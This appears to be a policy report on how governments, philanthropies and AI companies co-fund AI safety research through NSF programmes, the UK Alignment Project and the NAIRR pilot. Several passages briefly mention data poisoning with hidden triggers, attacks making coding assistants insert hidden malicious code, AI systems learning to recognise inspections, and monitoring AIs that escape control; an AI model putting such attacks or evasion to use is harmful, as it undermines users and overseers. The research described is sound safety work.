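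Only two projects were mainly about generative AI. Harvard researchers looked for mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT will behave as intended in both the near and the long term. A team from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois worked on algorithms that check and enforce safety constraints on what a model generates.

All the projects fit the call, but they cover only part of it. None of the 11 summaries has healthcare, criminal justice or finance as its main subject, although the call names all three. None mentions interpreting a model's internal logic, either. The summaries are only two or three lines long, so some teams may have done such work without NSF mentioning it.

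### New research or familiar research

Most of the winners seem to have kept working in fields they already knew. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which came out of a meeting of the programme's grant holders, most grant holders came from control theory, formal methods or the study of cyber-physical systems. Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a machine such as an aircraft on its intended course. Formal methods use logic to prove that a program meets its specification. In a cyber-physical system, software controls physical equipment.

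The abstract of the Georgia Tech project, given in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, repeats parts of the solicitation almost word for word, including a sentence on the weakness of testing a system "pointwise with respect to a fixed test set". The planned tools are control theory, formal methods and the study of multiple autonomous agents. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, who leads the project, already specialised in control theory and safe autonomy. The call clearly influenced how he described the research, but it is much less certain that it changed the research itself, since every applicant has a reason to borrow a funder's language.

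The Illinois project on safe learning in autonomous systems also drew on an existing partnership. Tucker, writing for the university's mechanical engineering department, notes that one of Naira Hovakimyan's two collaborators had been a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory.

Researchers could also interpret the call's main requirement in their own way. In an interview with Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, Nikolai Matni of the University of Pennsylvania said that people might use "end-to-end" for a guarantee on a full system, but that his team applied it to the process of designing and deploying one. The process is a loop:

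1. The team trains a robot in many varied environments to prepare it for problems they can predict.
2. The robot goes into the real world, where it monitors itself for situations outside its training.
3. When it meets one, it balances staying safe against collecting useful data about the problem.
4. The team uses the data to train a safer version.

Matni's example is a four-legged robot that slips on a patch of oil. The robot learns much more from the slip than from hours of walking on flat ground, and part of the project was finding a way to measure the value of such data. He told Mallon that he was "okay with losing a few robots". That is sensible for robots in a test field, but it limits how far the method can help with the most serious risks from advanced AI, where the worry is that the first failure could be too severe to learn from.

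The way NSF framed the call partly explains who won. Control theorists have long made claims of the form "this aircraft will stay inside these limits under these conditions". Nobody knows how to write an equally exact claim that a chatbot will never help a user do harm, because "harm" has no mathematical definition. By demanding precision, NSF favoured problems that researchers could already state precisely. The makeup of the applicant pool could also explain the result, and there is no way to tell how much each factor contributed without the rejected proposals.

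The outcome was mixed for Open Philanthropy. Its money helped pay for careful safety research, but most of that work was not closely related to the advanced general-purpose systems that motivated the grant. The programme may still have produced methods that apply to those systems, or brought students into the field who will later work on them, though a list of project titles would not show either benefit.

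### The grant holders' workshop

The grant holders met at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025. According to *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, an announcement by the university's ASSET Center, which hosted the event, the meeting was also meant to broaden the programme's scope. The organiser, Rajeev Alur, therefore brought in specialists in machine learning theory and language models. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* names roughly 80 people, including staff from NSF, IBM Research and the software company Galois, but lists nobody under a frontier lab or Open Philanthropy.

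The participants proposed a different agenda from the 2023 call. One of their four working groups discussed attacks and defences, which NSF had excluded. The group covered jailbreaks, data poisoning (tampering with training data so that a model misbehaves later) and attacks that extract private data or parts of the model itself. It thought data poisoning deserved more study in robots and in AI agents, which use outside software to carry out tasks. For instance, someone might plant a hidden signal in a robot's training data that later triggers dangerous behaviour.

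The group also recommended research on interpretability, on systems of several interacting models, and on models that reason at length before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1. Most of its questions were about attackers and errors. It said little about a capable model that pursues the wrong goal without any interference, though the 2023 call had mentioned this possibility.

Another working group acknowledged that the kind of guarantee the programme asked for is difficult to give. Formal verification can prove that a system behaves safely even in the worst case, but it becomes impractical as systems grow and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. Statistical methods work on larger systems but can miss rare events, and they rely on assumptions about real-world conditions that may be false. The group on attacks added that strong mathematical bounds on the behaviour of large language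 models are difficult to achieve in practice. One alternative is to place the model inside a larger system that contains any harm it causes.

These admissions are more informative than the report's case for further funding, which is the standard economic argument for public money and comes from researchers who would be well placed to receive it. The report also predates the surge in company and philanthropic spending on AI safety expected for 2026.

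### After the programme

NSF has since archived the programme's web page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. The solicitation had promised only two rounds, so the closure alone is not evidence that NSF lost interest in the subject or that the partners fell out.

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan adopted part of the same agenda, recommending federal investment in interpretability, control and robustness. The plan is closer to the workshop's agenda than to the projects NSF had funded, because interpretability was prominent at the workshop but absent from the first-round summaries. AI control was not a main theme of the workshop or the summaries.

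To act on a recommendation, however, an agency still has to find money in its budget, write a call for proposals and choose projects, and a co-funded programme also needs a private partner that agrees to join. Transformer pointed out that Britain announced its Alignment Project a week after the White House called for similar funding. The project already had £15 million and a list of partners when it was announced.

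## The Alignment Project: a UK-led fund backed by governments, foundations and AI companies

The Alignment Project funds research on AI control and on AI alignment, meaning methods that make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025), and had grown to over £27 million by February 2026. It has 16 backers, whereas each NSF programme had one or two private partners. Some of the backers are companies whose models UK AISI tests before release.

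UK AISI's *Grants* describes two smaller programmes that predate the Alignment Project. The Systemic Safety Grants went to 20 projects on the risks of relying on AI in areas such as hospitals, energy grids and financial markets. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered universities and non-profits between £50,000 and £200,000 per project for work on AI security. UK AISI names no private co-funder for either. The Alignment Project raised the usual maximum to £1 million, let companies apply and brought in outside money.

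The Challenge Fund also asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", a direct test of additionality. The Alignment Project had no such criterion, but applicants had to explain in their budget why they needed its help.

### Who gave what

The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists the first backers as British and Canadian public bodies, several private funders, Anthropic, and Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced six more backers and another £12 million, of which OpenAI supplied £5.6 million (47%).

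| Backers | Type | Contribution stated in the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | British public bodies | No amounts |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR | Government institute; research organisation with public and private donors | C$1 million for Canadian projects |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Government institute | No amount |
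| OpenAI | Frontier lab | £5.6 million in cash |
| Anthropic | Frontier lab | Computing resources, no amount |
| AWS | Cloud computing company | Computing resources, no amount |
| Microsoft | Technology company | "Support", no amount or form |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | Philanthropic funders and investors | No amounts |

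The coalition has not said how much of the money is public. OpenAI's grant is about 21% of the £27 million, so public bodies supplied at most about £21.4 million, or 79%. The actual amount is lower by whatever the other private backers gave.

It is also unclear whether the £27 million includes computing credits. In August 2025, UK AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that £15 million was available for research proposals, and separately mentioned a "substantial compute budget" with AWS and other providers. This suggests the credits came on top of the £15 million, but UK AISI does not say so directly. Anthropic's contribution is even harder to value. Transformer reported that the company would provide computing resources. Anthropic sells access to its models and does not run a public cloud, so these resources are probably credits for using its models.

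The fund is large for alignment research but modest for a government programme. Transformer pointed out that ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research and one of the project's backers, was already spending £59 million on its own Safeguarded AI programme, more than twice the total the Alignment Project later reached.

### From 800 applications to 60 awards

UK AISI's *How to apply* and the answers to applicants' questions describe a competition in two stages:

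1. Applicants sent a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and how they would solve it. UK AISI received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries.
2. After checks on eligibility and finances, research sponsors judged the proposals on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. A research sponsor is an expert whom UK AISI assigns to a project. This stage produced a shortlist of 101.
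3. Each shortlisted team had about four weeks to write a full application with its sponsor, who commented on the methods, the risks and the budget.
4. A separate panel assessed the full applications. The sponsors took no part, so that they could not favour projects they had helped to write.
5. A selection board made the final decisions, and 60 projects won funding.

Sixty of more than 800 applications succeeded, a rate of less than 7.5%. No more than about 13% of applicants made the shortlist, but 59% of the shortlisted teams won funding.

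UK AISI's own sponsors rejected about 700 proposals in a first sift, based on a few pages per proposal. The selection board and the final panel, whose independence UK AISI emphasised, turned down only 41 more, so at least 94% of the rejections came from the first sift. If UK AISI kept to its timetable of one week for the sift, the sponsors assessed more than 100 proposals a day.

A quick first sift is hard to avoid with 800 applications, and it saves most applicants from writing an unsuccessful full proposal. But it also gave UK AISI, the public institute leading the fund, far more influence over the outcome than the word "coalition" suggests. The four weeks of revision added to that influence, because a sponsor could steer a project towards UK AISI's priorities before the independent panel saw it. The sponsor's guidance was probably also the most useful help available to an economist or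 physicist who had never worked on AI safety.

Applicants came from 42 countries, but according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, the winners were in only eight.

### One competition, several contracts

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder in the coalition to review and score applications "according to their own criteria". A funder may also issue its own contract. Projects that UK AISI funds directly use a standard government agreement, which successful applicants cannot negotiate.

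In Canada, for example, Brooks reports that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) gave each of four teams $165,000 (presumably Canadian dollars) for one year, with a possible second year, plus computing resources and expert support. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where two of the four winners work, also says the money came from CIFAR's own AI safety programme.

CIFAR committed $1 million in total. The first year of the four projects costs $660,000, which leaves $340,000 for computing, support and extensions. Extending all four at the same rate would cost another $660,000, so CIFAR would have to find more money or extend only some of them.

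Unlike these parallel awards, OpenAI's grant looks like a payment into a pooled fund, because the company funded the Alignment Project as a whole rather than picking its own projects to support. AWS contributes in kind.

UK AISI told for-profit companies that they might receive venture capital, where a private backer invests in return for a share of the company. One reason may be British subsidy law, under which a business could be ineligible for a grant if it had received more than £315,000 in certain public support over three years. Venture capital could favour safety tools with paying customers over findings that anyone can use for free, because investors want the start-ups they part-own to sell something.

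The differences between contracts matter most for publication. NSF and Amazon required their grantees to publish results promptly. When applicants to the Alignment Project asked whether they would need approval to publish, UK AISI answered that any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of its money. It said researchers should check with their funder before publishing. It expected ordinary reporting rules to cover most grants, with more concern about commercial secrets where investors were involved. Such concern is reasonable for a start-up, but the answer left unclear whether a company funding a university team could ask it to delay publication.

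Researchers own what they invent, but they must give the Alignment Project a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use it. The project can pass this licence on to others, much as Amazon could in the fairness programme. UK AISI did not explain whether "the Alignment Project" means the government or every backer. If it means only the government, Anthropic and OpenAI would still benefit if officials shared the licence with them.

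UK AISI pays teams monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and it told applicants to expect monthly calls with their sponsor. If a team can't finish, the funders may end the award or ask for part of the money back. Payment in arrears is harder for a small non-profit than for a large university, though UK AISI would consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

### Could the companies influence the choice?

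OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's $7.5 million grant did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only allowed the project to fund more proposals that had already passed review. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that also backs the project, helps administer the grant.

The dates support OpenAI's account. Applications closed in September 2025 and UK AISI planned to decide by mid-November, while OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026. By then the call had been public for more than six months, and OpenAI described a large pool of proposals that experts had already assessed. OpenAI could have been in talks with UK AISI earlier, but there is no evidence that it used those talks to shape the list.

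OpenAI's grant also seems to have funded a good deal of research. The £27 million divided among 60 projects averages £450,000 each, so OpenAI's money covers about 12 projects that might have gone unfunded if no other funder had stepped in.

Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, however, already belonged to the coalition when the call opened, and the guidance let them score applications like any other funder. Applicants also had to let the "funding partners" process the information in their forms, and those partners could remove an application if it failed their financial and legal checks. At least on paper, Amazon therefore had more access than in the fairness programme, where NSF had barred it from seeing proposals.

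None of this shows that Anthropic or AWS did so. They may have supplied credits and left the rest to UK AISI. But applicants would then be relying on the companies' restraint, because UK AISI's guidance has no rule keeping corporate backers out of the selection. UK AISI promises only to consider conflicts of interest. OpenAI's statement is welcome, but it comes from a funder and covers only that funder's grant. A UK AISI rule that applied to every company would protect applicants better, and would change little for the coalition if the companies are already staying out.

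The advisory board raises a similar question. UK AISI says its expert advisers guide the project's "direction and research focus". One of them, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch. Another, Sydney Levine, is a researcher at Google DeepMind. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 awards. The field has few leading experts, and a board without such ties would be weaker. The advisers had no formal role in the selection steps that UK AISI published. Even so, the fund gave money to an adviser's organisation, and UK AISI could settle the matter by publishing who withdrew from which decision.

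### What the fund supports

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two goals: AI control, and designing systems that don't attempt dangerous actions in the first place.

Under these goals, UK AISI lists questions by academic discipline, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. This is a sensible way to recruit newcomers, since a game theorist can go straight to the questions in their own field. UK AISI admits that some areas have more detail only because it or its collaborators have worked on them. It also welcomes projects outside the list, and refers applicants who want ideas to the research lists of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The call therefore introduced applicants to the labs' view of the field without requiring them to follow it.

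Four of the funded projects give an idea of the range.

LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it should judge claims without pursuing goals of its own. The system also tracks where its information came from, to help it separate facts from opinions it has read online.

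Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying mechanism design to AI control. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested parties to behave well. Part of the project concerns memory. Unlike an employer, who can't make staff forget an audit, a developer can build an AI system that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. Such a system can't learn from experience how to recognise an inspection, but it also can't learn from its honest mistakes, so the developer has to decide what it should remember.

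**Predictable training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training to reduce its errors. An ordinary optimiser is a little like a ball that rolls downhill and settles in one of many valleys. Several valleys may be equally deep, so that the resulting models do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. It is hard to predict which valley the ball will reach. In the Stanford method, Energy Conserving Descent, the ball keeps moving without losing energy, and its movements follow a known probability distribution. The team wants to test the method at a meaningful scale and see whether it can steer training towards safer models.

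Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, one of the Canadian winners, is working on failures so rare that ordinary tests never find them. Brooks mentions standard statistical tools for rare events without naming them, but a simple example illustrates the idea. Suppose one request in a million is of an especially risky type, and a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1% of those. Its overall failure rate is one in 100 million, so a tester who tried 10,000 random requests would almost certainly find no failures. If she instead tries 10,000 requests of the risky type, she can expect about 100 failures. She then multiplies the 1% by one in a million to get the overall rate. This works only if she has identified the risky requests and knows how common they are, which is difficult for a system that people can ask anything.

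### Does this differ from what the labs do themselves?

OpenAI favours a division of labour in which the labs do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, and develop methods that keep up as models improve, while outside researchers do conceptual and theoretical work that may not fit any company's plans. It argues that today's main approach could fail. If every alignment team improves the same few methods and those methods stop working on more capable systems, there will be no alternatives to fall back on.

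The known projects fit this description fairly well. Mechanism design and a physics-inspired optimiser are not obvious priorities for a company preparing its next release, and LawZero's non-agentic checker departs from the industry's focus on increasingly capable agents. But UK AISI chose its three examples to show the range of the portfolio, so they may be more unusual than the typical project.

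The division of labour is also convenient for the companies, because theoretical work is unlikely to embarrass them soon. An outside team could embarrass them as early as next month by testing current chatbots for deception and publishing the results by brand, but none of the four projects above aims to do this. Jiang's comes closest, because a reliable way to measure rare failures would let outsiders compare one company's models with another's. The emphasis on theory has an innocent explanation too, since academics are good at it and can do it without access to secret models. UK AISI also tests current models itself, so it had less need to pay others to do so.

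The criteria may also have had some effect. Under the heading of practical use, UK AISI asked applicants to consider how their research "aligns with industry or regulatory needs" for developing and deploying AI safely. This is broader than the fairness call, whose projects were meant to help people accept AI, because it includes regulatory needs. A team could have proposed a test that a regulator would use to block a release, but a study questioning whether anyone should build more capable systems would have been hard to fit to this criterion.

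### Testing the companies that pay for the grants

The most serious objection to the Alignment Project is that UK AISI examines models from leading companies before release, and some of those companies now contribute to its grants.

UK AISI also needs the companies' cooperation to do its main job. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, concludes that UK AISI has more access to unreleased models than any other independent body. But this access depends on goodwill, not on a legal duty. The study cites an earlier warning by Araujo and colleagues that such close ties weaken the appetite for tougher enforcement and create a risk of regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, contrasts the voluntary testing in Britain and the United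 States with the European Union's AI Office, which was to gain binding powers in August 2026 over the most advanced AI.

Suppose UK AISI finds a dangerous ability in a new OpenAI model and the company disputes the finding. If UK AISI publishes anyway, OpenAI could give it less time with the next model, or decline to support another round of grants. Losing early access would damage the institute's central work, and without the grant, outside researchers would lose about 12 projects. OpenAI would not have to threaten to do either, because the officials involved can foresee both.

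On these numbers, the dependence on access is the much bigger problem, and it would exist even if OpenAI had given the project nothing. UK AISI's own budget comes from the science ministry, and OpenAI gave its £5.6 million for independent research, not for testing its models. The grant still makes matters somewhat worse, because the institute could lose that too. It also adds to larger ties between the companies and the British state, such as the credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered for its biosecurity laboratory.

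Having several backers provides some protection. OpenAI supplies a fifth of the fund, so it could not close the fund by leaving. A harsh finding about OpenAI's model would not necessarily trouble its competitor Anthropic. Having several backers helps less when the companies want the same thing, such as a standard they can all pass.

Another possible protection is to route company money through an intermediary. OpenAI's money reaches researchers through a fund that UK AISI leads and Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer. But Bollinger and colleagues argue that company money passed through an intermediary foundation may look independent but recreates the same dependence "at one remove", and that a monitoring body should treat it as cautiously as money straight from the industry. If the company can stop paying the foundation, the foundation has a reason to keep the company happy, and so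 does everyone the foundation pays.

Bollinger and colleagues were writing about a new international body that would watch for AI systems that are out of control, and did not examine the Alignment Project. They interviewed 14 experts, but their point about intermediaries is an argument, not a measured effect. The argument works well for an organisation that judges companies, but less well for a Stanford physicist who works on optimisers and does not assess OpenAI.

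Besides disguising the source of the money, an intermediary can limit the funder's influence over researchers. If UK AISI chooses the projects and someone other than OpenAI signs the contracts, OpenAI can't mark down a critic's proposal, stop her monthly payment or ask to see her paper. Of the five points of influence, the intermediary can therefore protect a researcher during selection, the contract and publication, but it can't stop OpenAI from refusing to pay for another round. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who signs the contracts that its money pays for, so even the protection during the contract and publication is uncertain.

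The intermediary therefore helps researchers more than it helps UK AISI. To protect the institute, the government would have to give it a legal right to test models, or move the grant programme to a body that does not evaluate companies. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, is already in the coalition and could run the programme. If it did, researchers would lose some of the expert help they get from UK AISI's own alignment team.

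Bollinger and colleagues suggest two smaller safeguards for their proposed body that would also suit the Alignment Project. The first would cap the share of the budget that any single funder may provide, though they don't name a figure. The second would require a written agreement for every gift of computing power, model access or staff time, to keep the giver from influencing priorities or publication. They think computing power needs particular care, because an organisation that runs its tests on a lab's machines is badly placed to judge that lab.

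### The second round

In February 2026 the science ministry and UK AISI announced that a second round would open that summer, but it did not open as planned. By August, UK AISI's web page *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that UK AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026".

UK AISI gave no reason in that notice and did not name a successor. It expected to run further academic grant programmes and directed researchers to its grants page for news. The Alignment Project had also accepted start-ups, non-profits and independent researchers, and it is unclear from the notice whether they could apply to the new programmes or whether companies and foundations would help fund those programmes.

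The change matters most to the more than 700 unsuccessful applicants. UK AISI had told them they could revise their proposals and reapply in future rounds. The change also affects the 60 winners, some of whom may have hoped for a second grant. UK AISI recommended that the projects it funded directly last only four to six months, and that Alignment Project awards in general last six to 24 months, so the shortest projects could have ended before any replacement opened.

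The Canadian winners are in a better position because CIFAR can extend their awards whatever the UK government decides. In March 2026, a month after announcing those awards, CIFAR granted over $1 million more for research on the social and technical challenges of AI safety.

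## Paying in computing time and model access: the National AI Research Resource pilot

Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) support the Alignment Project with computing resources instead of cash. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supports research in the same way on a national scale. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and with companies and non-profits. The partners contribute computing time, models, data, software and staff, and researchers apply for access.

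### Why cash is not always enough

An AI alignment theorist may need little beyond a salary, but a team that trains models repeatedly needs a lot of computing. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a guide for applicants, reproduces a request from a team that planned 200 training runs. Each run would take about 500 hours on an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, for a total of about 100,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the runs would cost $200,000, a quarter of the largest Foundation grant in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

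Researchers can buy computing from many suppliers, but only the company that holds a closed model's weights can give them access to its internal computations. An ordinary customer of a frontier lab can send prompts and read the answers, which is enough to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice but not to study the computations that produce it. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University that uses a public supercomputer to let researchers explore the internal computations of large language models. A public machine can support this work on any model whose weights are public.

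### What each side contributed

According to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, the pilot began with 10 other federal agencies and 25 private, non-profit and philanthropic partners. Public contributions included time on NSF-funded supercomputers and the Department of Energy's Summit machine, NASA datasets, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's advice on testing AI. NSF also lists what the private partners promised, sometimes with a dollar value.

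| Partner | Promised contribution |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud platform |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, plus access to models |
| Datavant | $2.6 million in access to its health-data tools and staff |
| Vocareum | $2.4 million in teaching software and cloud resources |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model access for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts; up to $250,000 for historically Black and minority-serving institutions |
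| AWS | Credits for at least 20 projects |
| Anthropic | Model access for 10 researchers working on climate change |

Omidyar Network and OpenMined each contributed $500,000, bringing the total for contributions with a stated dollar value to about $57 million. OpenAI's credits for safety and related research make up less than 2% of that. Microsoft and IBM also offered tools or datasets for trustworthy AI, whose value was not listed separately. Anthropic, which describes itself as an AI safety company, reserved its model access for climate research.

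These conditions show how an in-kind donation can shape a research agenda before anyone applies. A safety researcher who wanted to study Anthropic's Claude did not qualify for the access the company had promised, however good her proposal was. Anthropic may simply have wanted to support climate science, and it funds safety research elsewhere, but neither would change the effect on her project.

### What a donated credit is worth

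Donated computing is usually valued at list price, the amount an ordinary customer would pay. As an example of an "excellent" request, Michael and Middelkoop's guide gives one for access to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The applicants expected to use 50 million input tokens (fragments of text) a month at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million, which comes to $250 plus $1,125, or $1,375 a month. They made a small error, writing $1,335, and asked for $16,000 for the year.

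OpenAI's own cost may be much lower. Suppose a government puts $10 million in cash into a safety programme and a cloud company adds credits with a list price of $10 million. The announced total is $20 million, and the company appears to have paid half. If the credits cost the company only $3 million to provide, the two partners have spent $13 million, and the company's share is about 23%.

The company's share of the real cost is *cL*/(*P* + *cL*), where *P* is the cash the public partner pays, *L* is the list price of the company's credits, and *c* is the fraction of that price it costs the company to provide them. If *P* and *L* are equal, the company's share falls from 50% when *c* is 1 to about 9% when *c* is 0.1.

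Finding *c* is the hard part. A company with idle machines gives up little more than electricity and some staff time, but one whose machines are fully booked has to turn away a paying customer, so its true cost may be close to the full price. Promises of "up to" a certain amount make *c* even harder to find, since unclaimed credits cost the company almost nothing.

The gift is still worth what the researcher would otherwise have paid for equivalent computing, whatever it cost the company. If she would have paid $10 million, the credits are worth $10 million to her, but if she could have rented equivalent machines elsewhere for $6 million, they are worth $6 million. The company's cost matters when deciding how much recognition and influence it should get for its contribution.

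UIDP, an organisation that promotes partnerships between universities and companies, puts NSF's investment in the pilot at $30 million and private contributions in kind at $80 million. The priced contributions on NSF's own list total $23 million less than UIDP's private figure. The difference could be the value of gifts listed without a price, such as a million hours of chip time. By UIDP's figures, the private partners contributed 73% of the combined $110 million. If their gifts cost them only 30% of the stated value, their share falls to 44%. Both percentages leave out the other agencies' contributions, so the true private share is lower.

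### Hardware for open models

A larger partnership between NSF and Nvidia raises the same problem. In August 2025 NSF announced $75 million for a project to build open AI models for science, led by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Nvidia added $77 million in support, mainly advanced computing hardware. By the announced figures, Nvidia contributes slightly more than half. If its contribution cost it 30% of the stated value, its share would be about 24%. But Nvidia could probably have sold the same hardware, so it may have given up much more than that cost.

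This programme is meant to give American scientists capable models for their own fields, not to advance AI safety. Safety researchers may still benefit, because anyone can study an open model's weights and training data without a company's permission. For interpretability research in particular, this access could be more useful than a large credit for a closed model.

### How researchers get a share

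NAIRR's allocation process resembles a booking system for a telescope more than a grant competition. As Michael and Middelkoop describe it, a full-scale request goes through these steps:

1. The researcher submits a proposal of up to three pages, with a detailed estimate of the resources she needs.
2. At least two reviewers assess it. They consider its fit with the pilot's focus areas, its feasibility, the team's experience and whether the project can make progress soon.
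3. A committee matches the successful proposals to resources. Every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on it.
4. The committee may change the amount or type of resource, depending on the reviewers' advice and what is available.
5. The researcher gets access, usually for up to 12 months, and reports on her progress.

Companies therefore sit on the committee that allocates the resources they donate, which NSF would not have allowed in its fairness programme with Amazon. This arrangement is practical because the supplier knows whether a project will run on its machines. But applicants who request only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the pilot's non-government partners.

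The firewall doesn't protect safety researchers when they most need it, which is when they study a contributing company's own model. To test whether OpenAI's model deceives its users, a researcher has to request that model through NAIRR, and then she can't keep her proposal from the non-government partners. She could pay for an ordinary account herself or study an open model, but then NAIRR's private contributions are of no use to her.

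In 2025 the pilot added Deep Partnerships, a closer form of collaboration in which a supplier works directly with selected research teams. Project areas, deadlines and review arrangements vary by partner. In *Two Years In*, OpenMined welcomes the change as a way to sustain hands-on work. OpenMined is a non-profit that builds privacy tools and has few commercial interests to protect. A frontier lab in the same role would offer expert help but would also have considerable influence over the research.

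### Safety moves down the list

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for projects gave "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" priority over other subjects. This theme included testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret and defending them against attacks. All results had to be open and publishable. Projects were to finish within six months, which suited ready-to-run experiments better than slow exploratory work.

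The call gave 35 projects access to computing resources, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). Some examined the safety and security of language models or methods for protecting privacy. Others mapped damage to permafrost or identified agricultural pests, so the priority was applied loosely. Twenty-seven projects used NSF-funded systems and eight used the Department of Energy's. The companies' resources became available only in the next call, which opened in May 2024.

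By then safety no longer had special priority. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" as one of 13 focus areas for the second call, alongside cancer treatment and advanced manufacturing. In September 2025 Michael and Middelkoop listed six revised areas, none containing the word "safety". The closest area combined scientific discovery with "interpretability, security and trust".

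The main demotion of safety research came in May 2024, under the Biden administration, whose executive order had created the pilot. It therefore predates the change of government in January 2025, and the companies don't appear to be responsible either. NSF had said at the launch that it would follow with a broader call. A general-purpose resource has to serve biologists and engineers as well as safety researchers, and a narrow first call may have been a way to start quickly.

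The pilot still supported some useful safety work. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR computing to test whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal, and found that this was possible. That project and the Northeastern one are two of the five that NSF chose to highlight after two years, but that selection is poor evidence of how much of the computing went to safety.

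### From pilot to lasting programme

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026), but NSF is now making NAIRR a lasting part of its research infrastructure. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes a five-year, $35 million award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a new operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch reports that NAIRR has served about 900 research teams and educators so far, while NSF counts more than 800 research projects.

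The new money, $7 million a year on average, pays for coordination, a website, training and user support. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals for the centre, rules out spending it on the main computing hardware or on competitions to choose and fund resources. Researchers will therefore still depend on the resources that agencies and companies supply separately. NSF will review the centre after two years, and continued funding depends on the centre's performance and on whether money is available. MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators has reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law.

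### Strings attached to access

A company that gives researchers access rather than cash keeps its control for as long as the project lasts, instead of losing much of it once the money arrives. It can influence the research in several ways without reading a draft.

A company's terms of use can prohibit safety research. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 barred users from bypassing its safety measures and from using the model's output to develop competing models. Studying jailbreaks requires bypassing safety measures, and training a small model on a large model's answers to see whether bad behaviour spreads may come close to developing a competing model. NAIRR's rule that results must be publishable doesn't solve this, because researchers can't get results from tests they aren't allowed to run. Terms that require a company's consent before publication would conflict with the rule more directly.

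Suppliers can also withdraw. Michael and Middelkoop appear to list Nvidia's DGX Cloud, AWS and Google Cloud as "on pause" by September 2025. The suppliers may have paused because their commitments ended, not because they were unhappy with the research. Argonne had warned that resources might leave the pilot once projects had used up the promised amounts, and in *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*, Nvidia had promised support for only two years. Whatever the reason, a pause leaves new applicants without those resources. Losing a model can be worse than losing a cloud service, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that no longer runs. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, an early coding model, three days' notice that it would shut down access, then kept it available to researchers after they complained.

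Dependence on a single supplier makes both problems worse. A team can move a training run to another cloud with some effort, although software written for Nvidia's chips may need changes to run on a competitor's. But a team studying Claude can't switch to GPT. If the model's developer also offers the only affordable access to it, a researcher critical of the company has an obvious reason to be careful.

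The companies have serious reasons for some of these terms. In a company's logs, a scientist who asks for help with a biological weapon to test the safeguards looks much like a person who wants the weapon. If the company exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would make the same claim. Competitors can also use a model's answers to train a cheaper copy. A short delay before publication gives the company time to fix a flaw before others exploit it. These reasons do much less to justify an indefinite veto or a ban on publishing unfavourable comparisons between products.

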